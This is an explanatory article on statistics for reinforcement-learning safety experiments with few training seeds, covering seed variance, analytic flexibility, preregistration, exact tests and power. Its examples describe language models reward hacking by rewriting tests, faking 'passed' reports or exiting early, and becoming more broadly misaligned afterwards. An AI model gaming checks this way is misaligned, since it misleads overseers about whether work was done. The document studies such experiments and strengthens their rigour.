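# Analytic flexibility and preregistration in reinforcement learning safety experiments with few seeds

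## What do these experiments measure, and where does the analyst have a choice?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, a program can check whether code passes some tests, but a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. Exploiting such a flaw to earn high reward is called reward hacking.

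A safety intervention is a change to training meant to reduce an unwanted behaviour such as reward hacking. Researchers test one by training models with and without it and comparing how often the models hack. Because training is expensive, they often do only three to ten training runs per condition, and sometimes only one. With so few runs, the reported effect depends on decisions that researchers seldom fix in advance, such as which stretch of training to measure and what to do with runs that have not finished. Remedies from other sciences with the same problem include preregistration, in which researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, design and analysis before they know the results, and multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible analysis of the same data and report all the results.

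### From a flawed reward to a hack rate

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment small enough to show the whole mechanism. The task comes from a number game in which the player gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The model can edit two files, one with the problem and a blank for the expression, and the other with the test that checks the answer. It can therefore fill in a correct expression, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

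Khalifa and colleagues record two scores for each attempt. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. They use the true reward only for measurement, not for training. The hack rate is the share of a model's responses that exploit the flaw, and researchers can compute it exactly in an environment like this one.

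An experiment on an intervention compares hack rates between groups of trained models. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that evaluated its code. Some models trained with the loophole and no intervention, and others with the loophole plus an intervention, such as a penalty on every response that a monitor flagged as a hack. The researchers trained each version three times, for 200 steps each time, and then tested the resulting models on separate problems. The models hacked in about 79% of responses without an intervention and in about 0% with the penalty and a perfectly accurate monitor.

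A run is one complete training of a model under one condition with one seed. The seed is the number that initializes a run's random number generators, so it determines things like data order and initial weights. An arm is all the runs of one condition, so the simplest experiment has a baseline arm and an intervention arm. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that researchers save during training and can test later. The effect is the difference in outcome between the arms, here the intervention arm's average hack rate minus the baseline arm's.

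Seeds matter in RL because the model learns from its own attempts. If an early batch happens to contain a successful hack, training reinforces it, the next batches contain more hacks, and hacking can quickly become common. In another run, the first successful hack may come much later or not at all. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore end up with different hack rates.

### The AI Security Institute's reproduction

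A larger example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in its training environments also behaved badly on unrelated tests, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. Because Anthropic's models and environments are not public, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

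Golechha and colleagues had their models write programs for competition problems, after removing the problems that a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could solve in a single try. They left three exploits open. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report so that it read "passed". Passing the tests by any means counted four times as much towards the reward as using the right format. On problems this hard, hacking was the easiest way to get a high score. Some runs also had a KL penalty, which penalised the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour.

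Golechha and colleagues used different numbers of runs for different questions. In one setting, the instructions described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. They trained four models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, at three strengths of the KL penalty and reported one run for each of the twelve combinations. In another setting, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits and left the exploits out of the instructions. They used two seeds for each of the four models, eight runs in all. Both Olmo models learned to hack, and neither GPT-OSS model did. For comparison, they also trained models in the same way with the exploits disabled.

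The study came closest to testing a safety intervention in its experiments on inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, or even asks for it, in the hope that the habit will not spread to other behaviour. Golechha and colleagues tried six wordings, and the models learned to hack under all of them. On two of the misalignment tests, the worst results came from inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect. But with only one run per wording, nobody can separate the effect of the wording from that of the seed, which can matter a good deal. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in their seed scored 65% and 39% on one misalignment test. The researchers describe their inoculation results as less clear than Anthropic's.

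Golechha and colleagues were equally cautious about another finding. Two single runs, one with the KL penalty and one without, differed in how honestly the model's written reasoning reflected its hacking. They declined to attribute the difference to the penalty because they had not repeated the comparison with more seeds. Three months later, in the June 2026 follow-up post *Preliminary investigation*, UK AISI reported repeating it with three seeds for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, holding everything except the penalty constant. The difference appeared again. Three seeds are still few, but the order of events was sound because the researchers already knew which difference they were looking for when they started the new runs.

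### What the statistics refer to

Researchers comparing two arms usually report a p-value or a confidence interval. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention did nothing. By convention, a value of .05 or less counts as statistically significant. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimated effect, built by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. The false-positive rate is how often a procedure reports an effect when there is none. If researchers fix a test in advance and use the .05 threshold, its false-positive rate is 5%.

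All of these definitions refer to imagined repetitions of the experiment, where each repetition is a new training run with its own seed. Researchers can draw a thousand responses from a trained model in minutes, but those responses all come from one repetition. Researchers can learn a great deal about that model from them, but almost nothing about what the next run would have produced, because all thousand share the same seed and training history. If the run happened to find the exploit early, that chance event affects every response.

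A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let k be the number of runs in an arm and m the number of responses from each run. Let B be the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the true hack rates between runs, and W the standard deviation of single responses within a run. The variance of the arm's average is then

B²/k + W²/(k × m).

Suppose B is 10 percentage points and the hack rate is near 50%, which makes W about 50 points. If an arm has three runs with 1,000 responses each, the response term contributes an uncertainty of about 0.9 points and the run term about 5.8. An analyst who treats the 3,000 responses as independent counts only the response term and reports an interval about six times too narrow. Drawing a million responses would shrink the response term further but would not change the run term, which only more runs can reduce.

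Published papers do not always make clear which uncertainty they report. Golechha and colleagues draw 95% confidence intervals on their charts without stating what variation they cover. Where there is one run per combination, the intervals can reflect only the variation among responses. *Steering RL Training* averaged the 30 scores for each problem, from three seeds and ten responses per seed, then used a paired t-test, a standard test for matched measurements, apparently matching by problem. A small p-value from that test is good evidence that these trained models would differ on other problems of the same kind. It does not establish whether three new runs per arm would differ in the same way, and the researchers warn that a single run would often have misled them.

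### Researcher degrees of freedom

An analyst who has counted the runs correctly must still choose how to analyse them. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of collecting, selecting and analysing data. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) called these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. To show their effect, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 students and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger, going by their dates of birth, with a p-value of .040. The data were real and the statistical test was ordinary, but the result came from flexible choices that they left out of the write-up.

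Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 data sets with no real effect and 20 observations per condition, and counted how often at least one of several reasonable analyses was significant at .05. The last column below is an analogy to RL experiments and was not part of their simulation.

| Choice left open in the simulation | False-positive rate | Nearest equivalent in an RL safety experiment |
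|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Measuring late in training or over the whole run |
| Ten more observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | Waiting for further runs only if the first ones disappoint |
| With or without an adjustment for gender | 11.7% | Comparing arms as a whole or seed by seed |
| Any two of three conditions, or all three | 12.6% | Reporting whichever version of an intervention worked |
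| All four choices together | 60.7% | |

The percentages do not apply directly to an experiment with three seeds per arm, since the simulated data were well behaved and far more plentiful. But small liberties in analysis add up there too. In the simulations, none of the four choices alone takes the false-positive rate above 13%, yet a researcher who allows all four is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist.

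Simmons and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous decisions combined with a wish for a clear result, not to cheating. For example, they looked at how about 30 articles handled reaction times that were "too fast" to be genuine, and found cut-offs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds, among several other rules. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can sincerely defend any of them, including one that happens to give a clear result.

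Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem arises even when the researcher performs only one analysis. They distinguish a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best from one who runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. In their notation, the second researcher computes T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, T is the test and φ is the set of analysis choices, which depends on y. With preregistration, φ is the same whatever the data are. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers choose φ after seeing y, sincerely believe that they had only one analysis in mind, and take any criticism as an accusation that they tried dozens.

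Suppose a team running an RL experiment plots the hack rates of its first runs and sees that the curves separate towards the end of training. It decides to measure the last 100 steps, reasoning that a model needs time to discover the exploit and that the early steps are mostly noise. This is a good argument, but if the curves had separated early and met again later, the team could have argued just as well that the intervention delays hacking and that the average over the whole run is the proper measure. The team computes only one number in either case, but chance could have produced a finding in two ways, and the p-value accounts for only one. A p-value describes what would happen over repetitions of the experiment, so calculating it correctly requires accounting for what the team would have done with other data. Critics sometimes find it unfair to judge an analysis by what the team might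 have done. Gelman and Loken concede that this looks paradoxical, but answer that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted it.

Gelman and Loken note that analytic flexibility does the most harm when effects are small, samples are small and measurements are noisy, and that it would matter much less when real differences are large. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports hack rates under 3% with its intervention, on tasks where standard training gives rates of up to 100%. Choosing a different reasonable measurement window is unlikely to eliminate a gap that large. Flexibility is a greater concern for effects of ten or twenty points, which are about as large as the differences that a change of seed can produce.

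Cost affects which choices are tempting. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, applies both of these older papers to studies in which researchers prompt finished models. Trying another variant in such a study takes seconds and costs pennies, Vaccaro points out, so researchers can search through hundreds without leaving a trace. By contrast, a standard RL run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four high-end graphics processors, and runs of larger models cost far more. Few teams will train fifty extra models in search of a better result, but re-analysing the logs of runs they already have costs nothing.

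### A constructed example

The following data are invented to show how different choices affect the results from the same set of runs. A team trains a model for 400 steps on a task with a flawed reward, using seeds 1 to 6 in both a baseline arm and an intervention arm. It records the hack rate throughout and averages it over two metric windows, which are the training steps or checkpoints over which the outcome is measured. The late window covers the last 100 steps, and the other covers the whole run. When the team first analyses the results, the runs for seeds 1 to 3 have finished, while those for seeds 4 to 6 are queued, meaning submitted but not finished.

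Constructed data: hack rate in percent

| Seed | At first analysis | Baseline, last 100 steps | Intervention, last 100 steps | Baseline, whole run | Intervention, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finished | 62 | 41 | 38 | 36 |
| 2 | finished | 48 | 39 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | finished | 70 | 44 | 36 | 41 |
| 4 | queued | 35 | 58 | 22 | 40 |
| 5 | queued | 66 | 60 | 40 | 31 |
| 6 | queued | 52 | 49 | 33 | 35 |

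At the first analysis, the team has the top three rows. In the late window, the baseline runs average (62 + 48 + 70)/3 = 60.0% and the intervention runs average (41 + 39 + 44)/3 = 41.3%. The hack rate is 18.7 points lower on average with the intervention, and it is lower for each of the three seeds. A team could in good faith report this as a substantial reduction in reward hacking, consistent across seeds. But the result rests on three runs per arm, a window that nobody fixed beforehand, and an analysis made while half the runs were still queued.

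## How much do results differ between seeds when nothing else changes?

The formula for the uncertainty of an arm's average includes B, the spread of true hack rates between runs. Researchers cannot work out B from the training settings, so they have to train the same model several times, changing only the seed, and compare the results. Published comparisons show differences from under one percentage point to more than thirty. The small differences mostly come from average accuracy on maths and coding tests, and the large ones mostly from the measures of model behaviour that safety experiments use.

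### Ten identical runs in two groups

The best-known demonstration dates from 2017, when deep RL mostly meant training small neural networks to play video games or move simulated bodies. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) noted that several well-known code libraries included a tool to find the best random seed. The researchers asked whether choosing seeds alone could make a standard algorithm look significantly worse or a new one significantly better.

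Researchers trained TRPO, a common algorithm, ten times on Half-Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, changing only the seed between runs. They divided the runs into two groups of five and found a significant difference between the groups' average learning curves (t = -9.09, p = 0.0016). The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty of that difference, and with groups of this size anything beyond about 2.3 in either direction counts as significant. On a second task, Hopper, the same procedure gave no significant difference (p = 0.18). Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) presented the Half-Cheetah comparison again, with the same figures, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, and warned that researchers often averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger number.

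We can't tell from the figures how often such a result would occur. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them would be significant at .05 even with a sound test. Putting the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other would typically give a t of about 4 and a p-value of about .003, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Islam and colleagues write that they formed the groups "randomly", while Henderson and colleagues write only that they split the runs. Neither team reports whether it tried other divisions.

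The test is also unusual. Both teams describe an average two-sample t-test across the entire training distribution, which apparently means that they ran a test at many points along the learning curves and averaged the results. The numbers fit that reading, since a single t-test on five runs per group with t = -9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, not the reported 0.0016. An average of p-values is not a p-value, so 0.0016 is not the probability of getting such a gap by chance. The demonstration still shows that two five-run averages of the same algorithm can look like results from two different algorithms.

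The same exercise can be done with the constructed data, where the six baseline runs have hack rates of 62, 48, 70, 35, 66 and 52% in the last 100 steps. These runs can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. In one division, the runs at 62, 70 and 66% average 66.0%, and the runs at 48, 35 and 52% average 45.0%. This gap of 21.0 points is larger than the 18.7 points that the team found for its intervention at the first analysis, even though all six runs come from the same arm. Four of the ten divisions give a gap of more than 10 points.

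### Noise from evaluating a single run

Some of the variation between measured results has nothing to do with training. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games, using three algorithms and ten seeds for each combination, and then had each agent play its game 100 times. The agents were no longer changing, but their scores often varied widely from one play to the next. In Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. With one algorithm on Q\*bert, individual agents' scores fell into two clusters, and the overall average of 2,425 points was among the scores they got least often.

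In another of Clary and colleagues' examples, all ten agents had similar score distributions. A researcher who watched each agent play only two or three games would have seen differences and could easily have attributed them to the seeds. In Space Invaders, by contrast, the two clusters appeared only when they pooled the agents. They recommend running each trained agent many times and reporting the whole distribution, which takes far less compute than training more agents.

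Language model scores also vary between seeds, especially on short tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) evaluated nine already trained models 20 times each with different seeds. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In the paper's later, standardised comparison, one 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME'24 but only 0.3 on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

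Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain any models, so these seeds affected only how the models generated their answers. Their figures do not estimate B, but they show how noisy evaluation can produce an apparent training effect. The developers of OpenRS, a set of RL-trained models, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several maths tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over repeated evaluations, they found no significant improvement over the model OpenRS started from. Another RL-trained model, DeepScaleR, kept its advantage.

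For a hack rate, researchers can separate the two kinds of variation with the quantities from the earlier formula. If they test each run on m responses, the variance of the measured rates across runs is about

B² + W²/m.

If the hack rate is near 50% and each run has 100 responses, evaluation noise alone has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the true rates have a standard deviation of about √(64 − 25), or 6.2 points. With 1,000 responses per run, the evaluation noise drops to 1.6 points, and almost all of the measured spread reflects real differences between the trained models.

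### What the seed controls

In the small networks of 2017, the seed set the initial weights, the numbers that training adjusts. RL on a language model normally starts from an existing model, so every run can begin with the same weights. Runs can still start from different weights when researchers train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the full model. In *DAGent* (2026), which trains agents to research answers to questions, the seed determined both the adapter's initial values and the order of the training data.

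*WinDOM* (2026), which trained a small model to find items on a computer screen, gives an unusually exact account of what its seed changed. The seed selected 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, set their order, and controlled the random choices the model made when generating its attempts. All three runs started from byte-identical weights and the final evaluation involved no randomness, so all the variation between runs arose during training.

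Randomness matters more in RL than in supervised fine-tuning, where two runs on the same data set learn to copy the same fixed examples. In RL, each run learns from its own randomly generated attempts, so an early difference between runs tends to grow. GRPO, a widely used RL method for language models, reinforces the attempts that score above the average for the same problem. One lucky attempt can therefore change the direction of the next update.

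Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly. When two words are nearly equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then changes too. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the same already trained models on five computing clusters and found that accuracy on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over several seeds. During training, a changed response also affects the next update, so two runs with the same seed can diverge.

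### Accuracy after RL on language models

Recent measurements on language models are more reassuring, at least for accuracy, than the experiments of 2017, which might suggest that any RL result from three seeds is close to worthless. Besides *DAGent* and *WinDOM*, three papers from 2026 report three training seeds per condition: *The Illusion of Diversity* on mathematics, *Correctness vs Efficiency* on programming, and *QLPO*, whose method aims to shorten the model's responses without losing accuracy.

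| Source | Model size (parameters) | Variation in accuracy across three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 billion | standard deviation 0.4–0.6 points |
| *QLPO* | 3 and 7 billion | standard deviation 0.4–0.7 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | standard deviation about 0.7–1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | standard deviation about 0.5 points or less |
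| *DAGent* | 8 billion | standard deviation under 1.6 points |
| *WinDOM* | 4 billion | highest minus lowest, 0.4–0.9 points |

These differences are small and include whatever evaluation noise remained. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method beat standard GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points for every seed at both model sizes. Results are probably stable because the reward in such experiments itself measures correctness, so training pushes every run towards the same result, and because averaging over many problems removes much of the remaining noise.

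Properties that the reward constrains less can vary more in the same runs. In *QLPO*, the standard deviation of average response length was 12 to 17% of the mean, while accuracy barely varied. In one 32-billion-parameter setting of *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the share of programs that exceeded resource limits had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 points for accuracy.

Even small variation between seeds can change which method appears better when the effect is just as small. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares standard GRPO with a modified version, Cue-GRPO, on competition mathematics. With seed 42, which the researchers used for their main experiment, Cue-GRPO solved 8.6% of problems at the first attempt and GRPO solved 7.6%. With the other two seeds, GRPO led by 8.4% to 8.3% and by 8.7% to 8.2%. Averaged over all three seeds, Cue-GRPO's lead shrinks from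 1.0 point to 0.1. Results were more consistent with 256 attempts per problem. Cue-GRPO then led for every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, and its lead was again largest with seed 42.

### Measures of behaviour

Safety experiments usually measure more than whether a model answers correctly. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. The model reasons in writing before it decides. To test whether the content of that reasoning affects the decision, they measured how often the decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway and, separately, when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. The dependence gap is the share of decisions that changed with filler minus the share that changed with half the reasoning. Before RL, these shares were 40.3% and 27.7%, a gap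 of +0.126. A positive gap means that keeping half of the real reasoning helped preserve the original decision.

Mendi and Bent then compared two rewards, with three seeds each. One counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Dependence gap, seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | -0.070 | +0.110 |
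| With a bonus for dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the simpler reward, the gap changed sign between seeds. Yet each of the six gaps was statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested it across the evaluated conversations. Training only seed 2 would have produced a negative gap (p = 0.0015), and training only seed 3 a positive one (p = 0.00000025). Both results could be correct for the models tested and still be misleading about the reward. A team that trained one run per reward could have reported anything from a drop of 0.047 to a rise of 0.180 from adding the bonus, depending on which two runs it had.

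The reported figures also make it possible to roughly separate evaluation noise from variation between training runs. The p-values imply an uncertainty of about 0.02 from evaluating any one run. The three gaps under the simpler reward have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so evaluation noise explains very little of their spread. Under the reward with the bonus, the standard deviation is about 0.024, barely more than evaluation noise. Three runs give only a crude estimate of spread, but the difference suggests that two arms of one experiment need not be equally variable. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers comparing rewards should treat the training run, not the single test item, as the unit of analysis.

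*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a paper on RL for models that handle images and text, also distinguishes between comparing specific checkpoints and comparing distributions over seeds. It reports a single training run for most versions and states that its tests on those runs compare only the checkpoints. One version had two seeds, with gains of 1.0 and 0.7 points. Pooling 21,342 question records gave p = 0.00027, but the paper still describes two seeds as only an indication of the variance.

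*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports a much larger figure. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models to misbehave, then tried seven consistency training methods on them. In one method, Diverse-Decoding, the model produces three answers by different procedures, a separate ranking model picks one, and the original model trains on that answer. Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points.

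The 28.6-point spread reflects differences between models as well as seeds, because it pools five seeds for each of five models, and the models responded very differently. Africa and Mani list the best method for each model, and Diverse-Decoding was best for three of them, with reductions of 61.3, 44.7 and 36.7 points. Its overall average was 27.7, so its average reduction for the other two must have been close to zero. If those figures are averages over the five seeds, differences between models account for at least four fifths of the variance, and the typical spread between seeds is about 13 points or less. Part of that is evaluation noise, since the hacking test had only 24 tasks. Thirteen points would still be substantial, but the training was supervised fine-tuning, so the figure may not carry over to RL.

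Other supervised experiments also show large differences in behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data and scored how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but a gap of 0.09 could easily change which of two safety measures looks better.

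The seed can also affect one behaviour strongly and leave another unchanged. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with three different seeds. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. The paper reports that accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change tested in the data or training recipe.

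Some behavioural measures are more stable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that repeating one fine-tuning procedure five times produced a spread that was small compared with the effects being studied, which were typically 30 to 60 points. The researchers chose a setting where they expected high variance, and the spread included noise from testing each model on only 200 to 245 usable responses.

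None of these experiments gives a good estimate of B for hack rates after RL. The nearest evidence is from Golechha and colleagues, whose two Olmo runs differed by 26 points on a misalignment test, but two runs are too few to estimate the spread. Researchers planning a safety experiment therefore cannot safely rely on the half-point figures from work on accuracy. They need to run their own baseline repeatedly and score it on the behaviour they intend to report.

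### Behaviours that appear suddenly

A standard deviation is a good summary when most runs lie near the average, but for some behaviours the runs split into two separate groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, models that differed only in their seed split into one group that did well and another that did badly. The choice of which seeds to plot could make the ability appear to improve smoothly with model size or to jump suddenly.

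*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps to changes inside the network. The researchers studied language models of five sizes, with ten different initializations of each. Abilities emerged abruptly, and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention pattern that the task required, which is a particular way of drawing on earlier words. Whether a run can do the task depends on whether it has formed the pattern, so few runs fall in between.

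Those experiments studied abilities acquired in ordinary training, not reward hacking, but RL has a similar threshold. GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts, so, as Mendi and Bent point out, a prompt provides no learning signal when all the attempts lead to the same choice. Training therefore cannot reinforce hacking until some attempt contains a successful hack.

A simplified calculation shows how widely the step at which a run first hacks can vary. Mendi and Bent used 128 attempts per training step, eight at each of 16 prompts. Suppose a model trained with batches of that size initially hacks once in 10,000 attempts. About 23% of runs would then contain a hack within the first 20 steps, while about 8% would still have none after 200. If hacking spreads quickly once it starts, most runs would be hacking heavily at step 200 and a few hardly at all, even though all had the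 same settings.

Averages over a few such runs can be badly wrong. Suppose that half of all runs learn to hack and reach a hack rate of 80%, while the other half stay at 5%. The true average is 42.5%, which is far from the rate of any single run. Now compare two arms of three runs each, where the intervention has no effect. In about 22% of such experiments, one arm would contain at least two more hacking runs than the other, and the reported average hack rates would differ by at least 50 percentage points. The two groups of runs would be visible in a chart with one point per run, but not in a bar showing only the average.

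## What can three, five or ten seeds show?

Seeds alone can produce large gaps between arms. Researchers therefore need to know how often chance would produce a gap as large as theirs, and in very small experiments they can find out by counting.

### The smallest p-value an exact test can give

In a permutation test, the analyst first assumes that the intervention had no effect. Each run would then have had the same hack rate in either arm, so the labels "baseline" and "intervention" are arbitrary. The analyst computes the gap between the arms for every possible assignment of the labels. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a gap at least as large as the observed one.

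With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to label three of the six runs "intervention". At the first analysis of the constructed data, the baseline runs had hack rates of 62, 48 and 70% in the last 100 steps, and the intervention runs had 41, 39 and 44%. Every intervention run hacked less than every baseline run, so no other labelling gives a larger gap. Swapping all the labels gives an equally large gap in the opposite direction, which a two-sided permutation test also counts, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three runs per arm, this test can never give a lower p-value, even if the hack rate falls from 100% to 0%.

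A one-sided test, which counts only reductions, could reach 0.05. But researchers would have to choose it before seeing the data, and it could not detect an intervention that backfires.

If both arms use the same seeds, the simplest exact test is the sign test, which uses only which arm did better for each seed. In the constructed data, the hack rate was lower with the intervention for all three seeds. If the intervention did nothing, the rate would be lower with it for any one seed with probability 1/2, and for all three with probability 1/8. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, the smallest possible with three seeds. Swapping the labels within each seed and comparing average differences gives the same minimum.

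| Runs per arm | Ways to assign the labels | Lowest p-value, permutation test | Lowest p-value, sign test on matched seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

A permutation test needs at least four runs per arm to reach significance at .05, and a sign test needs at least six matched seeds. With so few runs, the permutation test is significant only if every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other, and the sign test only if the same arm scores higher on every seed.

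### How a t-test gets a smaller p-value

A standard t-test on the same six constructed runs gives p = 0.047, which counts as significant. The test divides the 18.7-point gap by its uncertainty of 6.6 points, giving t = 2.83. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a t at least that large.

The t-test makes assumptions that the permutation test does not. It assumes that hack rates across runs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, in its original form, that they vary equally in both arms. Three runs per arm are too few to check either assumption. Equal variability looks doubtful here, since the standard deviation is 11.1 points for the baseline runs and only 2.5 for the intervention runs. Welch's t-test, which allows unequal spreads, gives p = 0.09. An analyst could defend any of the three tests, but only the original t-test makes the result significant.

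The t-test allows for the poor estimate of the spread that a few runs give. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a 95% confidence interval for one arm's average extends 4.30 standard errors either side with three runs, 2.26 with ten and about 1.96 with a thousand. The interval for the difference between two arms also narrows with more runs. If each arm has a standard deviation of 10 points, it extends about 23 points either side with three runs per arm, 15 with five and 9 with ten.

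Some researchers use the bootstrap instead because it does not assume a normal distribution. The analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the observed runs, allowing repeats, computes the gap each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. The weakness is that three observed runs must represent every run that could have happened. In the constructed data, every resampled baseline average is at least 48% and every resampled intervention average is at most 44%, so the interval must exclude zero. The same happens whenever the arms do not overlap, and with three runs per arm, chance alone separates them in 2 of 20 cases. The bootstrap's false-positive rate is therefore at least 10%, twice the intended 5%.

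*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example in which Welch's test and the bootstrap both detected a difference that did not exist. It ran the same program on two sets of five seeds and compared the results as if they came from two algorithms. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

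Colas and colleagues chose that example to make a point, but they also measured how often such errors occur by repeatedly dividing 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They recommend Welch's test with a threshold stricter than .05, and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. They raised that minimum to 50 in a follow-up that tested more methods, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019).

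The follow-up also advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm. This warning applies to the version tested there, which relabels the runs at random many times and produced too many false positives in small samples. An exact test, which counts every possible assignment of runs to arms, does not have this problem.

### How often a real effect goes undetected

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. It depends on the number of runs, the significance threshold, and the size of the effect relative to the spread between runs.

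Colas and colleagues work through a calculation for two variants of an algorithm on Half-Cheetah, starting with a pilot of five runs per variant. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382, and the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990. The difference is about 1.2 times the typical standard deviation, comparable to a 12-point drop in hack rate when runs have a standard deviation of 10 points.

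The next step is to suppose that 1,382 is the true difference and ask how often a new experiment would detect it. With N runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is

√(1341²/N + 990²/N).

With five runs per arm, the standard error is 745, so the true difference is 1.85 standard errors. A one-sided test at the .05 level requires about 1.88, so it would miss the effect 51% of the time. With ten runs per arm, the standard error falls to 527, the true difference becomes 2.62 standard errors and the threshold drops to 1.74. The test would then miss the effect 19% of the time. The more common two-sided test would miss it about 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten.

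The pilot is a weak point in this method because five runs tend to underestimate the spread slightly and can, by chance, underestimate it badly. In one example from Colas and colleagues, the calculation gave 17 runs per arm with the correct spread, but only seven with a plausible underestimate from a five-run pilot. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more than most language model experiments use in total.

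*A Hitchhiker's Guide* simulates the power of Welch's test for a range of effect sizes. The table below converts two of these effect sizes into hack rates, assuming normally distributed runs with a standard deviation of 10 points in each arm.

| Runs per arm | Chance of detecting a 10-point effect | Chance of detecting a 20-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 55% | 99% |

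It takes 20 runs per arm to detect the 10-point effect 86% of the time. With three runs per arm, the Mann–Whitney test, which compares only the rank order of the runs, detected nothing in these simulations because its lowest possible p-value is 0.10.

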